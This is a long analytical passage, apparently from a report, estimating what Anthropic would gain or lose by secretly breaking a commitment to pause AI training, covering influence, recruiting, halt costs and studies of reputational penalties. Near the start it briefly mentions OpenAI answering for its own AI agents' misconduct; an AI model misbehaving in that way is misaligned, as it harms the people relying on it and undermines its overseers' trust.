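OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes the suggested measure, which is how well a model predicts text. On December 4 Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on that measure and offered to collaborate, although he thought companies could easily game the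 measure.

OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival, therefore proposed pacing AI development less than three months after Amodei first did. Its proposal appeared on November 30, the same day as Amodei's second essay, so it can hardly have been a reaction to that essay, but it may well have built on his first. This is the best sign in 2026 that others still follow Anthropic's lead. But trust probably played a small part. OpenAI had to answer for its own agents' misconduct, and it proposed a measurable limit, which a company is more likely to want if it doesn't plan to rely on its rivals' good faith.

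### What a breach would cost in influence

Anthropic kept much of its influence after the February withdrawal because most of what it achieved in 2026 did not require anyone to believe its promises. A concealed breach would do the most harm where its influence depends on people trusting those promises. The estimates below assume that Anthropic secretly broke a pause commitment and the public later found out.

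| Form of influence | How far it depends on trust | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety techniques | Very little, because others can test them | Small |
| Setting practices that rivals copy | Partly, because a practice must look genuine to attract staff or customers | Moderate |
| Proposing laws | Partly, because lawmakers can read a bill but rely on companies for many of the facts | Moderate, and larger for self-policing |
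| Reporting on its own risks | Almost entirely, unless outsiders can check | Large |
| Joining a coordinated slowdown | Heavily, until companies can verify one another's conduct | Large |

The last row matters most for Anthropic's strategy, because the company has said since February that only collective action can make AI safe. A company that argues for collective action and then secretly defects gives everyone else a reason not to cooperate. Rivals would reasonably doubt that the leading company would keep an agreement negotiated with them if it had broken a promise it wrote for itself.

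Critics would also have a new argument about Anthropic's motives. Trent and others already suspect that Anthropic talks about catastrophe to sell its products or hold back its competitors. Anthropic can now point to contracts it gave up and a model it delayed. If it had secretly trained a model that was too dangerous under its own policy, many people would conclude that it had never believed its warnings, and might take them less seriously.

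Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 about political backlash against its safety positions. Some officials dislike its calls for regulation, so abandoning a pause might win it a little goodwill from them. That goodwill would be unreliable, because the same officials could cite the broken commitment the next time Anthropic asked for a law.

### A breach as an argument for binding law

Breaking the commitment would probably help the people who want to regulate Anthropic. Karpf already argues that industry monitoring fails without government enforcement, and a proven breach would be a vivid example of this. It would also cast doubt on the disclosure laws Anthropic supported in 2025, which are useful only if companies are truthful about what they do.

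Part of this effect would suit Anthropic, which says it wants binding rules. If a scandal led Congress to require independent testing and embedded evaluators, the company would achieve several of its stated goals. But it would have less say in the details. In June it asked for limits on the government's power to block models and for the option of private evaluators. Lawmakers are more likely to grant such requests to a company they consider honest. After a breach, they might prefer government inspectors, wider powers to stop training and heavy penalties for false statements.

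The commercial damage to Anthropic from stricter laws would be limited, because OpenAI and Google would have to follow the same rules. Anthropic might even be better prepared, since it adopted some of the practices early. But a limit on the speed of AI development would hold back whichever company was ahead, and in late 2026 that was often Anthropic.

Politics would limit how quickly any of this could happen. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. A breach by one company would be unlikely to persuade that many members unless it also caused visible harm.

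The White House could act sooner. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that officials were considering whether to give the Accord legal force. The argument for keeping it voluntary is that companies will police themselves, and a quiet breach by the company best known for safety would badly weaken that argument. But this administration has generally wanted AI companies to move faster. If it did act, it might require audits and stronger security but still let Anthropic train its next model whenever the company liked.

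## Recruiting and pay

Anthropic depends on a fairly small number of people who can choose where to work. If it broke a pause commitment, some of those who cared about the promise might turn down a job there or ask for higher pay. The company could easily afford the extra pay, but money might not attract the safety and security specialists it needs most.

### Why recruits say they join

In the November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates, and that many of them joined because of some "responsible or positive practice". When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of this practice. He claims that after a few candidates do this, the rivals almost always take more interest in the practice. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) quotes Amodei describing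 in 2024 how he had recruits write a document listing their reasons. After five of these, he said, "the other company gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing.

Amodei did not give figures or name the practices. The original promise to pause was probably one of those practices, since Drake Thomas conceded that the policy played some role in recruiting. But other recruits may have come for Anthropic's published safety research, and future candidates drawn by that research would have less reason to stay away over a broken promise.

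Candidates also have good reason to give the answer Anthropic wants to hear. Every applicant goes through a culture interview. *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026) reports that an interviewer asked one applicant to imagine Anthropic abandoning its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock falling to zero. Another applicant wrote on an anonymous forum that they had honestly said they would not be happy about that, and "the interviewer didn't seem to like that answer". *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (Huxiu, 2026, in Chinese) reports that a low score in this interview can disqualify a candidate who has passed every technical test, though well-argued criticism of the company counts in a candidate's favor.

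Some applicants spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, which can teach them to talk about the mission. Amodei makes his request after people have accepted an offer, which removes some of the pressure, but they are still talking to the chief executive. A source told Mills that Amodei himself has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

### Hiring and retention in 2025

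The jobs people take are better evidence than what they tell an employer. Fortune (2025) reported that SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. The ratio for Google DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic's two-year retention was also higher, at 80 percent, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI.

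SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (July 2025) reported that 88 percent of people offered technical jobs at Anthropic accepted, as did 95 percent of those offered jobs in sales and related work. An Anthropic recruiter helped SignalFire prepare the article, so these figures are not fully independent.

The method has weaknesses too. SignalFire (2025) drew on a database of more than 650 million people, but its analysis of job moves relies on LinkedIn profiles, which people are slow to update after a layoff or retirement, according to the Israeli technology news site CTech. Someone who resigned in protest and took no new job might not show up in the data for months. Fast growth also skews the ratios, because a company that hires heavily takes in more people from everywhere.

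DeepMind lost engineers to Anthropic at an even higher ratio than OpenAI did, although it had no scandal comparable to OpenAI's broken promise of computing power for safety research. Most of the movement therefore probably had other causes, such as Anthropic's growth and the quality of its models.

Some evidence suggests that staff accepted less money to stay. When Meta made enormous offers to AI researchers in 2025, Amodei refused to match them, saying it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He said employees were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop, a technology news site. But those employees held shares in a company whose value was rising quickly, so some may have expected to make more money by staying.

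### Little sign of damage after February 2026

The available figures from later in 2026 don't show that dropping the pause commitment hurt recruiting. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind's Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) reported in August that a quarter of the researchers leaving DeepMind were joining Anthropic, including Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May. Huxiu describes a human resources worker in London who announced in February that she had joined Anthropic. She received more than 1,000 connection requests and had to ask job seekers to stop calling her.

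Dataford's *The State of the Tech Job Market in 2026* (2026) covers more than 200,000 people who used its interview-preparation service between January and June, and lists Anthropic among the companies drawing growing interest. In August the recruiter J.C. Christian ranked Anthropic as the US technology company whose staff are hardest to poach, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site. OpenAI came second and Elon Musk's xAI third. Neither OpenAI nor xAI relies on a reputation for caution, so a company can evidently keep its staff without one.

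None of this is strong evidence. Christian's ranking is one recruiter's judgment, and Dataford combines the weeks before the February change with the months after it. In June 2026, *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (2026) gave retention rates of 80, 78 and 67 percent for Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, the same as in 2025. These figures most likely come from the same data as the 2025 ones, so they can't be used to tell whether retention changed. SignalFire (2026) grouped Anthropic with five other AI companies in its new edition and published no separate retention rate for it.

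It would be hard to isolate the effect of the broken promise even with good data, because so much else changed. Two days after dropping the promise, Anthropic defied the Pentagon, which probably impressed many of the people who cared about the promise. Working there also became much more lucrative. When the company sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, the average stake of its 5,300 employees was worth more than $40 million, and an estimated 598 employees besides the founders had over $100 million, Fore reported. New recruits don't get those stakes, but they can see what earlier recruits received.

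Junior technical jobs also made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring as AI agents did more of the work, according to the company's own study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Experienced engineers have more employers to choose from than beginners do, so this shift alone could change the share of job offers that candidates accept.

The share listing will also make future data on resignations harder to interpret. On the first day of trading, Palazzolo raised the possibility in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that newly rich staff would leave. If many resign in 2027, outsiders may not be able to tell who has lost faith in the company and who has simply made enough money. Wealth also makes it easier for staff to resign on principle.

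### Staff opinion in late 2026

Reports from inside the company are less flattering than the hiring figures. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Researchers and employees who knew about the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

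Mills does not break the sources down by company, and people who talk to a reporter about their fears are not a representative sample of 5,300 employees. Still, two dozen is a lot of sources for a story of this kind. Anthropic replied that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and pointed to its delay in pretraining. A recruit who believed that statement and later learned that Anthropic had secretly broken its commitment to pause would have good reason to feel deceived.

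Jacob Coxon's resignation in September showed that at least one researcher cared enough to leave. Three former employees and two others familiar with Anthropic told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

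These opinions matter for hiring because a safety researcher who is considering Anthropic will probably ask people like Coxon and Adler for advice. Many in that community have already given up on the company, so a breach would not change their minds. But Anthropic could still lose those who think it is flawed but honest about what it is doing, because a quiet breach would take away their main reason for joining.

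### What the extra pay might cost

If Anthropic quietly broke a pause commitment and the public found out, recruits who would have accepted less money for the sake of the mission would want as much as they could get elsewhere. No public figures exist for how many such recruits there are, how much less they accept, or how long their distrust would last, so the first three rows of this table are assumptions.

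| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-motivated recruits per year (assumed) | 50 | 200 | 500 |
| Extra pay for each, per year (assumed) | $100,000 | $300,000 | $1 million |
| Years of hiring affected (assumed) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Extra pay in the final year | $10 million | $180 million | $2.5 billion |
| Total over the period | $15 million | $360 million | $7.5 billion |

The calculation also assumes that everyone hired stays until the end of the period, so the annual cost grows with each year's hires. In the middle case, Anthropic pays the premium to 200 people in the first year ($60 million), 400 in the second ($120 million) and 600 in the third ($180 million).

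The middle assumptions start from Anthropic's job advertisements. Fore, in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, counted more than 600 open jobs around the start of November, including over 60 in AI research and engineering and 50 in security. If Anthropic filled that many research and security jobs twice a year, almost entirely with people who accepted less pay for the mission, it would hire about 200 such people a year. That share is generous, but it makes up for not counting safety-minded people in other jobs. The $300,000 premium is half of $600,000, the midpoint of the base salaries Anthropic offered staff software engineers. Three years is a guess at how long recruits would remember the scandal.

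The middle estimate averages $120 million a year, which is about 0.18 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue of $68 billion, or less than a day's revenue. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, and the high estimate for five years is less than 6 percent of that.

Anthropic's pay policy could raise this cost. The company does not negotiate offers, and Amodei declined to match Meta's offers out of fairness to other staff. If Anthropic could not pay skeptical recruits more without paying everyone more, a $300,000 raise for all 5,300 employees would cost about $1.6 billion a year, or 2.3 percent of revenue. The company would probably make exceptions to the policy before doing that, or pay part of the premium in shares.

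For most jobs, Anthropic could make more offers instead of raising pay. At the 2025 acceptance rate of 88 percent, it needs about 114 offers to fill 100 technical jobs. If a breach cut the rate to 80 percent, it would need 125. Anthropic has so many applicants that making the extra offers would be only a minor inconvenience.

### Why a few specialists could matter more

The pay calculation assumes that Anthropic can win back the recruits it puts off by paying more. A researcher who thinks the company is lying about dangerous models may refuse to join at any salary. A higher salary would also do little to keep an experienced employee whose shares are already worth $40 million.

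Such people have become harder to do without, because AI agents now produce more work than employees can check. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, the agents Anthropic's staff worked with interactively were doing six hours of work for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Human attention now limits how much useful work the agents can do, and hiring managers increasingly look for judgment and the ability to work independently. An expert who knows which results to distrust can therefore affect far more work than before. Agents could do some of this checking, but Anthropic can't rely on them entirely to decide whether its models are safe, because the agents are models of the same kind.

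Too little safety and security work can also delay a new model, as the November delay showed. In recent months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that build and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, Nolan reported. The company can fill some gaps with its own staff, but each transfer takes an engineer away from building models, and a newcomer to alignment needs time to learn the field.

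A breach meant to avoid a delay could cause one if it drove away experienced specialists. Suppose ten left, and the next model came out later because their work took longer. Anthropic's sales average about $185 million a day, so losing even one day's sales to the delay would cost more than a year of extra pay in the middle case.

If Anthropic broke its commitment to pause, probably only a small number of people, perhaps a few dozen, would leave or decide not to join. Researchers who want to study the most advanced models have few places to work, and many would decide that Anthropic was still the best of them. But the first to leave would probably be people who had joined to make AI safe, whom Anthropic would find hardest to replace.

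## What an actual halt would cost

Anthropic has a financial reason to break a pause commitment only if keeping it would be expensive. The expense depends on what the company stops and for how long. If it stops only training new models, it can still earn money from the ones it already sells. Anthropic has enough cash to get through a halt of several months. The larger cost would come later, if rivals' models kept improving and Anthropic's did not.

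### Four kinds of halt

| Kind of halt | What keeps earning | What stops | When sales suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back one release | Every model already on sale | General sales of the new model | At once, but only by what the new model would have added |
| Delaying a training run by weeks | Every model on sale, and any finished ones awaiting release | One training run | Months later, when the delayed model would have gone on sale |
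| Stopping frontier training for months | Models on sale, and improvements that need no new training run | Work on all new frontier models | Once Anthropic has released everything it had in preparation |
| Stopping indefinitely | Existing models, until rivals offer something clearly better or cheaper | The growth Anthropic needs to pay its future bills | Slowly at first, then permanently |

Holding back a finished model wastes money that Anthropic has already spent on training it. But the company can reverse that decision in a day once its safeguards are ready, whereas weeks lost from a training run are harder to recover.

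The commitments in Appendix A would probably lead to the shorter kinds of halt. If Anthropic had to delay because it was in the lead, it might lose that lead but wouldn't fall far behind. Matching careful competitors' safety measures could take longer. Neither commitment requires an indefinite halt. The only suggestion of one is Amodei's remark that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could build AI safely.

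### Revenue, cash and commitments

Anthropic updated its S-1 on November 2 with results for July to September 2026. Revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion the previous quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Quarterly growth slowed to about 47 percent, from about 144 percent the quarter before.

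Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million. It mainly blamed the $5 billion it spent on short-term computing power, which costs much more than capacity it books years ahead. Another $2 billion was a non-cash charge for a donation-matching program, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge.

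Mowshowitz calculated from the original S-1 that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Nolan gives a figure of $146.6 billion for the end of September, including a credit line. The November share sale raised another $81 billion, but not all of it went to the company. Existing shareholders were selling too and would keep the money from their own shares, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

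Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), about $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

The first year's bill is slightly more than the $68 billion Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. With $131 billion on hand, Anthropic could pay that bill almost twice even if it sold nothing. But from October 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $116 billion a year, or 1.7 times current annual revenue. Kahn quotes the company telling investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for them. A halt of a few months would not threaten Anthropic's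 survival, but a halt that permanently ended its growth could, unless the company got out of many of these contracts.

### Which bills would continue

Kahn reported that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on running its models for customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development. Serving customers took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue. If Anthropic could cancel its research computing on the day it stopped training, the halt would leave it with more money at first.

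Anthropic can't cancel most of that spending so quickly. Some of its long-term contracts are take-or-pay, meaning it owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. It would also keep paying salaries and funding safety research, which needs its own computing power and would be the purpose of the halt.

During a halt, Anthropic could use some of its training computers to serve customers. It rents a lot of computing power at short notice because it doesn't have enough, and it could let those expensive rentals lapse. Not every data center suits both training and serving customers, but a delay of a few weeks might waste very little capacity and could even save money. A longer halt could waste more, because Anthropic would run out of short-term rentals to drop.

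Anthropic could then try to end or postpone some of its contracts. About $213.8 billion of the commitments, or 24 percent, come with termination rights or conditions that the parties have yet to meet. Some of those rights may belong to the suppliers, and using them may cost money. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore end a $15 billion annual expense after paying about $3.75 billion during the notice period.

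Anthropic might also resell capacity, if its contracts allow it. SpaceX does something similar by renting computing power to Anthropic, which competes with SpaceX's own AI model, Grok. The most likely buyers would be other AI companies, and some would use the machines to train the kind of model that Anthropic had stopped training. A company that halted for safety reasons might therefore have to choose between paying for idle computers and speeding up its rivals.

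Amazon and Google are shareholders, so they would have reason to be patient about payment, but only up to a point. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A halt that reduced sales might therefore also reduce the money available to survive it. Anthropic can put off payment by covering chip rent with $42 billion of notes involving the chip company Broadcom, but the interest compounds at 9 percent instead of falling due in cash. If the full amount were outstanding for a year, the debt would grow by about $3.8 billion.

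### How falling behind turns into lost sales

The leading models were very close in late 2026. On October 28, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then available only to selected users, took first place on the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. By November 17, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. The next day Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall and found it about as good as Fable 5.2 at coding, at half the cost per task.

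If Anthropic stopped releasing models, it could lose first place within weeks. Most customers would move gradually, starting with new projects. Even that would matter a great deal, because Anthropic's existing customers have been rapidly buying more. Its S-1 gives a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. If that expansion stopped, Anthropic's growth would suffer long before it lost customers.

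Mowshowitz thought weaker models had slowed Anthropic's growth in the third quarter, which may have been a mild example of what a halt would cost. The size of the loss depends on how much Anthropic would otherwise have grown. It added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Had it added $6.8 billion again, third-quarter revenue would have been about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent, higher. Had it repeated the second quarter's 144 percent growth, the difference would have been about $11 billion, but no company can keep more than doubling its revenue every three months.

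The smaller figure is the better guide, and weaker models probably explain only part of it. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced the quarter's growth by about $600 million, though Anthropic may have offered some of them because rivals had become more attractive. Anthropic also released new models throughout the period. During a long halt it would have none to release, so it would probably lose more.

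Competition from free models would also make it increasingly hard for Anthropic to charge a premium during a halt. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed ones in early December. If Anthropic's models stopped improving and open models kept advancing at the same pace, customers could soon download one with similar scores and run it wherever they liked. Benchmarks don't capture everything customers value, such as reliability and support, so three months into a halt would be too early to expect a mass departure.

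Anthropic could respond by cutting its prices sharply. Running the models takes so little of its revenue that it could still cover that cost, but it would have much less left for research and for the computing bills that start rising in late 2027.

On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A halt to frontier training would interrupt that plan. It could also set Anthropic back by more than the length of the halt, because a rival that kept training could use each model to speed up work on the next. Constantin reported that, the day before Amodei announced the November delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent leap.

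Companies list many risks in an S-1 partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. A short delay may also set Anthropic back by less time than the delay lasts. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only a few days. That estimate assumes that other research continues, and much of that research also improves products.

### Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

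In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at hacking. Selected organizations could use it to secure their software, but ordinary customers couldn't buy it. On June 9 Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Most customers therefore waited about two months for a model of that class.

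Revenue rose 144 percent in the same quarter, so the restriction didn't stop the business from growing. Sales might have grown even faster if everyone had been able to buy Mythos Preview, but a quarterly total isn't enough to tell how much faster.

The circumstances were also unusually favorable for withholding Mythos. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, so customers probably couldn't have bought that ability from a competitor. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to offer such a large model to everyone. It would probably lose more by holding back a model that rivals could already match.

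### Nineteen days without two models

In the second halt, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This was more disruptive than postponing a release because customers lost models they could already use, and anyone who had built software on those models had to switch to another one.

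All 19 days fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day, or about $2.4 billion over 19 days. If the withdrawal cut sales by a tenth during that time, Anthropic lost about $240 million, or 2 percent of the quarter's revenue. That loss would be impossible to see in a quarter when revenue more than doubled. It could also have been smaller, because customers could switch to older Claude models.

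Some customers may have tried a rival in June and stayed with it, which would have reduced sales in the third quarter. But Mowshowitz explained the third-quarter slowdown without mentioning the withdrawal.

The case is little evidence of how customers would react to a voluntary halt. Anthropic could blame the government in June, and customers had reason to hope the models would come back. If it withdrew a model by choice, they might worry it would do so again. Anthropic could avoid much of that worry by halting before it releases a model.

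### The November delay

The delay Amodei announced on November 30 postponed a training run but left existing products on sale, including Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had launched three weeks earlier. Any lost sales will come in 2027 or later, because the next model will reach customers later than it would have. Outsiders will therefore learn almost nothing about the cost of the delay from revenue for the last quarter of 2026.

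Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Anthropic's losses will also continue past January. Nolan reported that dozens of the technical staff it moved to safety and security will stay there indefinitely. Their work may improve the product, but they have less time to make the next model more capable.

The separate pause in general releases could reduce sales sooner. Constantin says some launches were delayed while Anthropic improved its misuse classifiers, so the company is presumably already missing some revenue. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, but he gave no dollar figure.

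### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. The price would probably have fallen if investors had expected the delay to ruin the company. But the rise doesn't show that they thought the delay would cost the company nothing, let alone increase its profits.

The opening price alone can't separate investors' reaction to the delay from their reaction to other news they learned at about the same time. Over the preceding weekend, Nolan reported, rumors had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Some investors may have bought because the rumors made its technology look more powerful. Others may have feared a security disaster and felt relieved when Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. His essay also asked Congress to slow the whole industry, and such a law could protect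 Anthropic's position.

The stock was also very new. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) reported that Anthropic had priced its shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78. November 30 was only the seventh day of trading, so investors were still working out what the company was worth and had little history for judging a 7 percent move. Moves of several percent can also follow fairly ordinary news. Even before the listing, according to Mowshowitz, prediction markets had cut Anthropic's implied value by about 4 percent on news of slower growth.

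A better test would compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies over several days and across several delays. Even if the postponement accounted for the whole 7 percent, that would show only that investors welcomed a six-week wait. They might react very differently to a six-month delay or a halt with no end date.

Investors who disliked a long halt couldn't easily prevent it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and a special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes for the other directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its public purpose and the interests of people it affects against shareholders' profits. A falling share price would still make new money more expensive to raise and reduce the value of the shares that help keep staff.

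### A rough cost for each kind of halt

The estimates below cover only lost sales. They leave out the cost of idle computers, savings on short-term compute and any benefit to Anthropic's reputation. They also assume that rivals don't pause.

| Kind of halt | Assumption | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| One release held back for six weeks | The new model would have raised sales by 5 to 10 percent | $0.4 billion to $0.8 billion |
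| One training run delayed by six weeks | Between one and three models each reach customers six weeks late | $0.4 billion to $2.3 billion |
| Frontier training stopped for six months | At the low end, Anthropic loses a tenth of a year's sales; at the high end, its growth stops for two quarters | $7 billion to $38 billion |
| Frontier training stopped indefinitely | Growth stops, and sales later decline | Up to $54 billion in the first year of lost growth, and eventually most of the business |

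Six weeks of sales at the third-quarter pace come to about $7.8 billion, and the first two rows are based on losing 5 to 10 percent of that for each late model. Anthropic attributed its 47 percent growth in the third quarter to new models and products. It had several releases that quarter, so 5 to 10 percent for each is a reasonable guess. The second row has a higher maximum because a late model can also delay its successors.

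The high figures for the longer halts assume that Anthropic's quarterly revenue would otherwise have kept rising by $5.4 billion each quarter. If growth stopped for two quarters and then resumed at the old pace, revenue would be $5.4 billion lower in the first quarter and $10.8 billion lower in each of the next three. These losses would begin some time after training stopped, because Anthropic would still have finished models to release. If growth was going to slow anyway, as the company tells investors to expect, the high figures overstate the loss.

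All four estimates would be much lower if rivals halted too. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) made this point cynically in June, when Anthropic said it would like the world to have the option to pause. The post called it "pretty convenient" for competitors to stop while Anthropic had billions of dollars coming in. In a joint pause, Anthropic would still have to pay for its computers, but its customers would have no newer model to switch to.

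## Comparing the cost of a breach with the cost of a halt

A company that cared only about money would compare the cost of keeping a pause commitment with the cost of secretly breaking it. Halting is certain to cost money, while a secret breach damages Anthropic's reputation only if somebody finds out. The company would therefore have to estimate the chance of being caught.

### The break-even test

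Call the chance of discovery p, the money Anthropic would lose if outsiders discovered the breach L, and the cost of halting H. On average, a breach costs p multiplied by L. In money terms, it is therefore cheaper than a halt when

p × L < H

Dividing both sides by L gives the break-even chance of discovery, H ÷ L. If halting would cost $1 billion (H) and discovery would cost $4 billion (L), the break-even chance is 25 percent. A company that thought discovery less likely than that would expect to save money by cheating. If H is larger than L, cheating is cheaper even when discovery is certain.

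The idea behind the test comes from *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), in which the economists Klein and Leffler asked when the prospect of future business keeps a seller honest. In their model, no court enforces promises, and buyers can't tell good quality from poor until they have bought the product. A seller can profit once by promising high quality and delivering something cheaper to make, but every buyer then hears about it, and the seller loses all its future high-quality sales.

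That threat keeps a seller honest only if the extra profit it expects from future sales, valued in today's money, is greater than the one-time gain from cheating. A seller whose price only just covers its costs has no future profit to lose, so it cheats even when it is certain to be caught. At an interest rate of 5 percent, an extra profit of $1 a year forever is worth $20 today, so it outweighs any one-time gain of less than $20.

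So a high chance of discovery won't deter a company from breaking a promise that its customers don't care about. Klein and Leffler thought a seller could reassure buyers by spending conspicuously on its brand, because it would lose that investment if it cheated. Anthropic has similarly invested in a reputation for safety. But that investment gives Anthropic a reason to keep a pause commitment only if customers would leave over a breach.

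Cheating would also be easier for Anthropic than for the sellers in the economic model. Their buyers learn a product's quality by using it, but Anthropic's customers could use an AI model for years without learning that the company had trained it too early.

### What companies lose when misconduct comes out

Researchers use share prices to estimate reputational losses. They measure how far a company's market value falls when its misconduct becomes public, subtract fines and other legal costs, and attribute the rest to lost reputation.

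Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott published an early study of this kind in 1993. According to the University of Washington, where Karpoff taught finance, the study covered 132 cases of alleged or actual corporate fraud between 1978 and 1987. The companies lost an average of $60.8 million in market value. Fines, restitution and other legal costs made up only 5.5 percent of that, and the rest came from lost future sales and higher costs. Karpoff later applied the finding to the energy company Enron. He argued that Enron still had profitable operations when its accounting scandal broke, but that they depended on buyers and sellers of electricity trusting it to honor its deals.

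In the United States, news of misconduct often comes out in stages over several years, which makes its effect on share prices hard to isolate. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by studying Britain, where regulators at the time usually announced nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty. They began with 341 cases from January 2001 to January 2011 and kept 40 after removing unlisted companies, leaked investigations and cases where other news could have confused the result. For each case, they compared the company's share price over the three days around the announcement with the price predicted from its usual relationship to the market.

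| Average, as a share of market value | All 40 cases | 26 cases that harmed customers or investors | 14 cases that harmed third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share price | −1.68% | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation | 0.27% | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Change attributed to reputation | −1.41% | −2.31% | +0.43%, statistically no different from zero |

A bank that missold mortgage products harmed its customers, and its market value fell by much more than the penalty. Investors hardly reacted when a bank failed to guard against money laundering, which harmed third parties (people who don't trade with the company).

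Armour and colleagues found a reputational loss of 1.41 percent, about five times as large as fines and compensation together. The often-quoted figure of nearly nine times compares the loss with fines alone, which averaged 0.15 percent.

The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but it depends on only 14 third-party cases, and 29 of the 40 companies were in finance. When the researchers expanded the sample to 80 by putting back cases they had excluded, the average fall shrank from 1.68 to 0.92 percent and was significant on only one of their two tests. They also cite a large study of corporate lawsuits that found smaller reputational losses than earlier work had.

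Research on pollution supports the same conclusion, though. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost market value when they broke environmental laws, but only about as much as their legal penalties. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary of the same title by the investment firm Mirova, though the researchers had data on fines for only 148 of them. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the result and again found no significant reputational penalty in more recent data.

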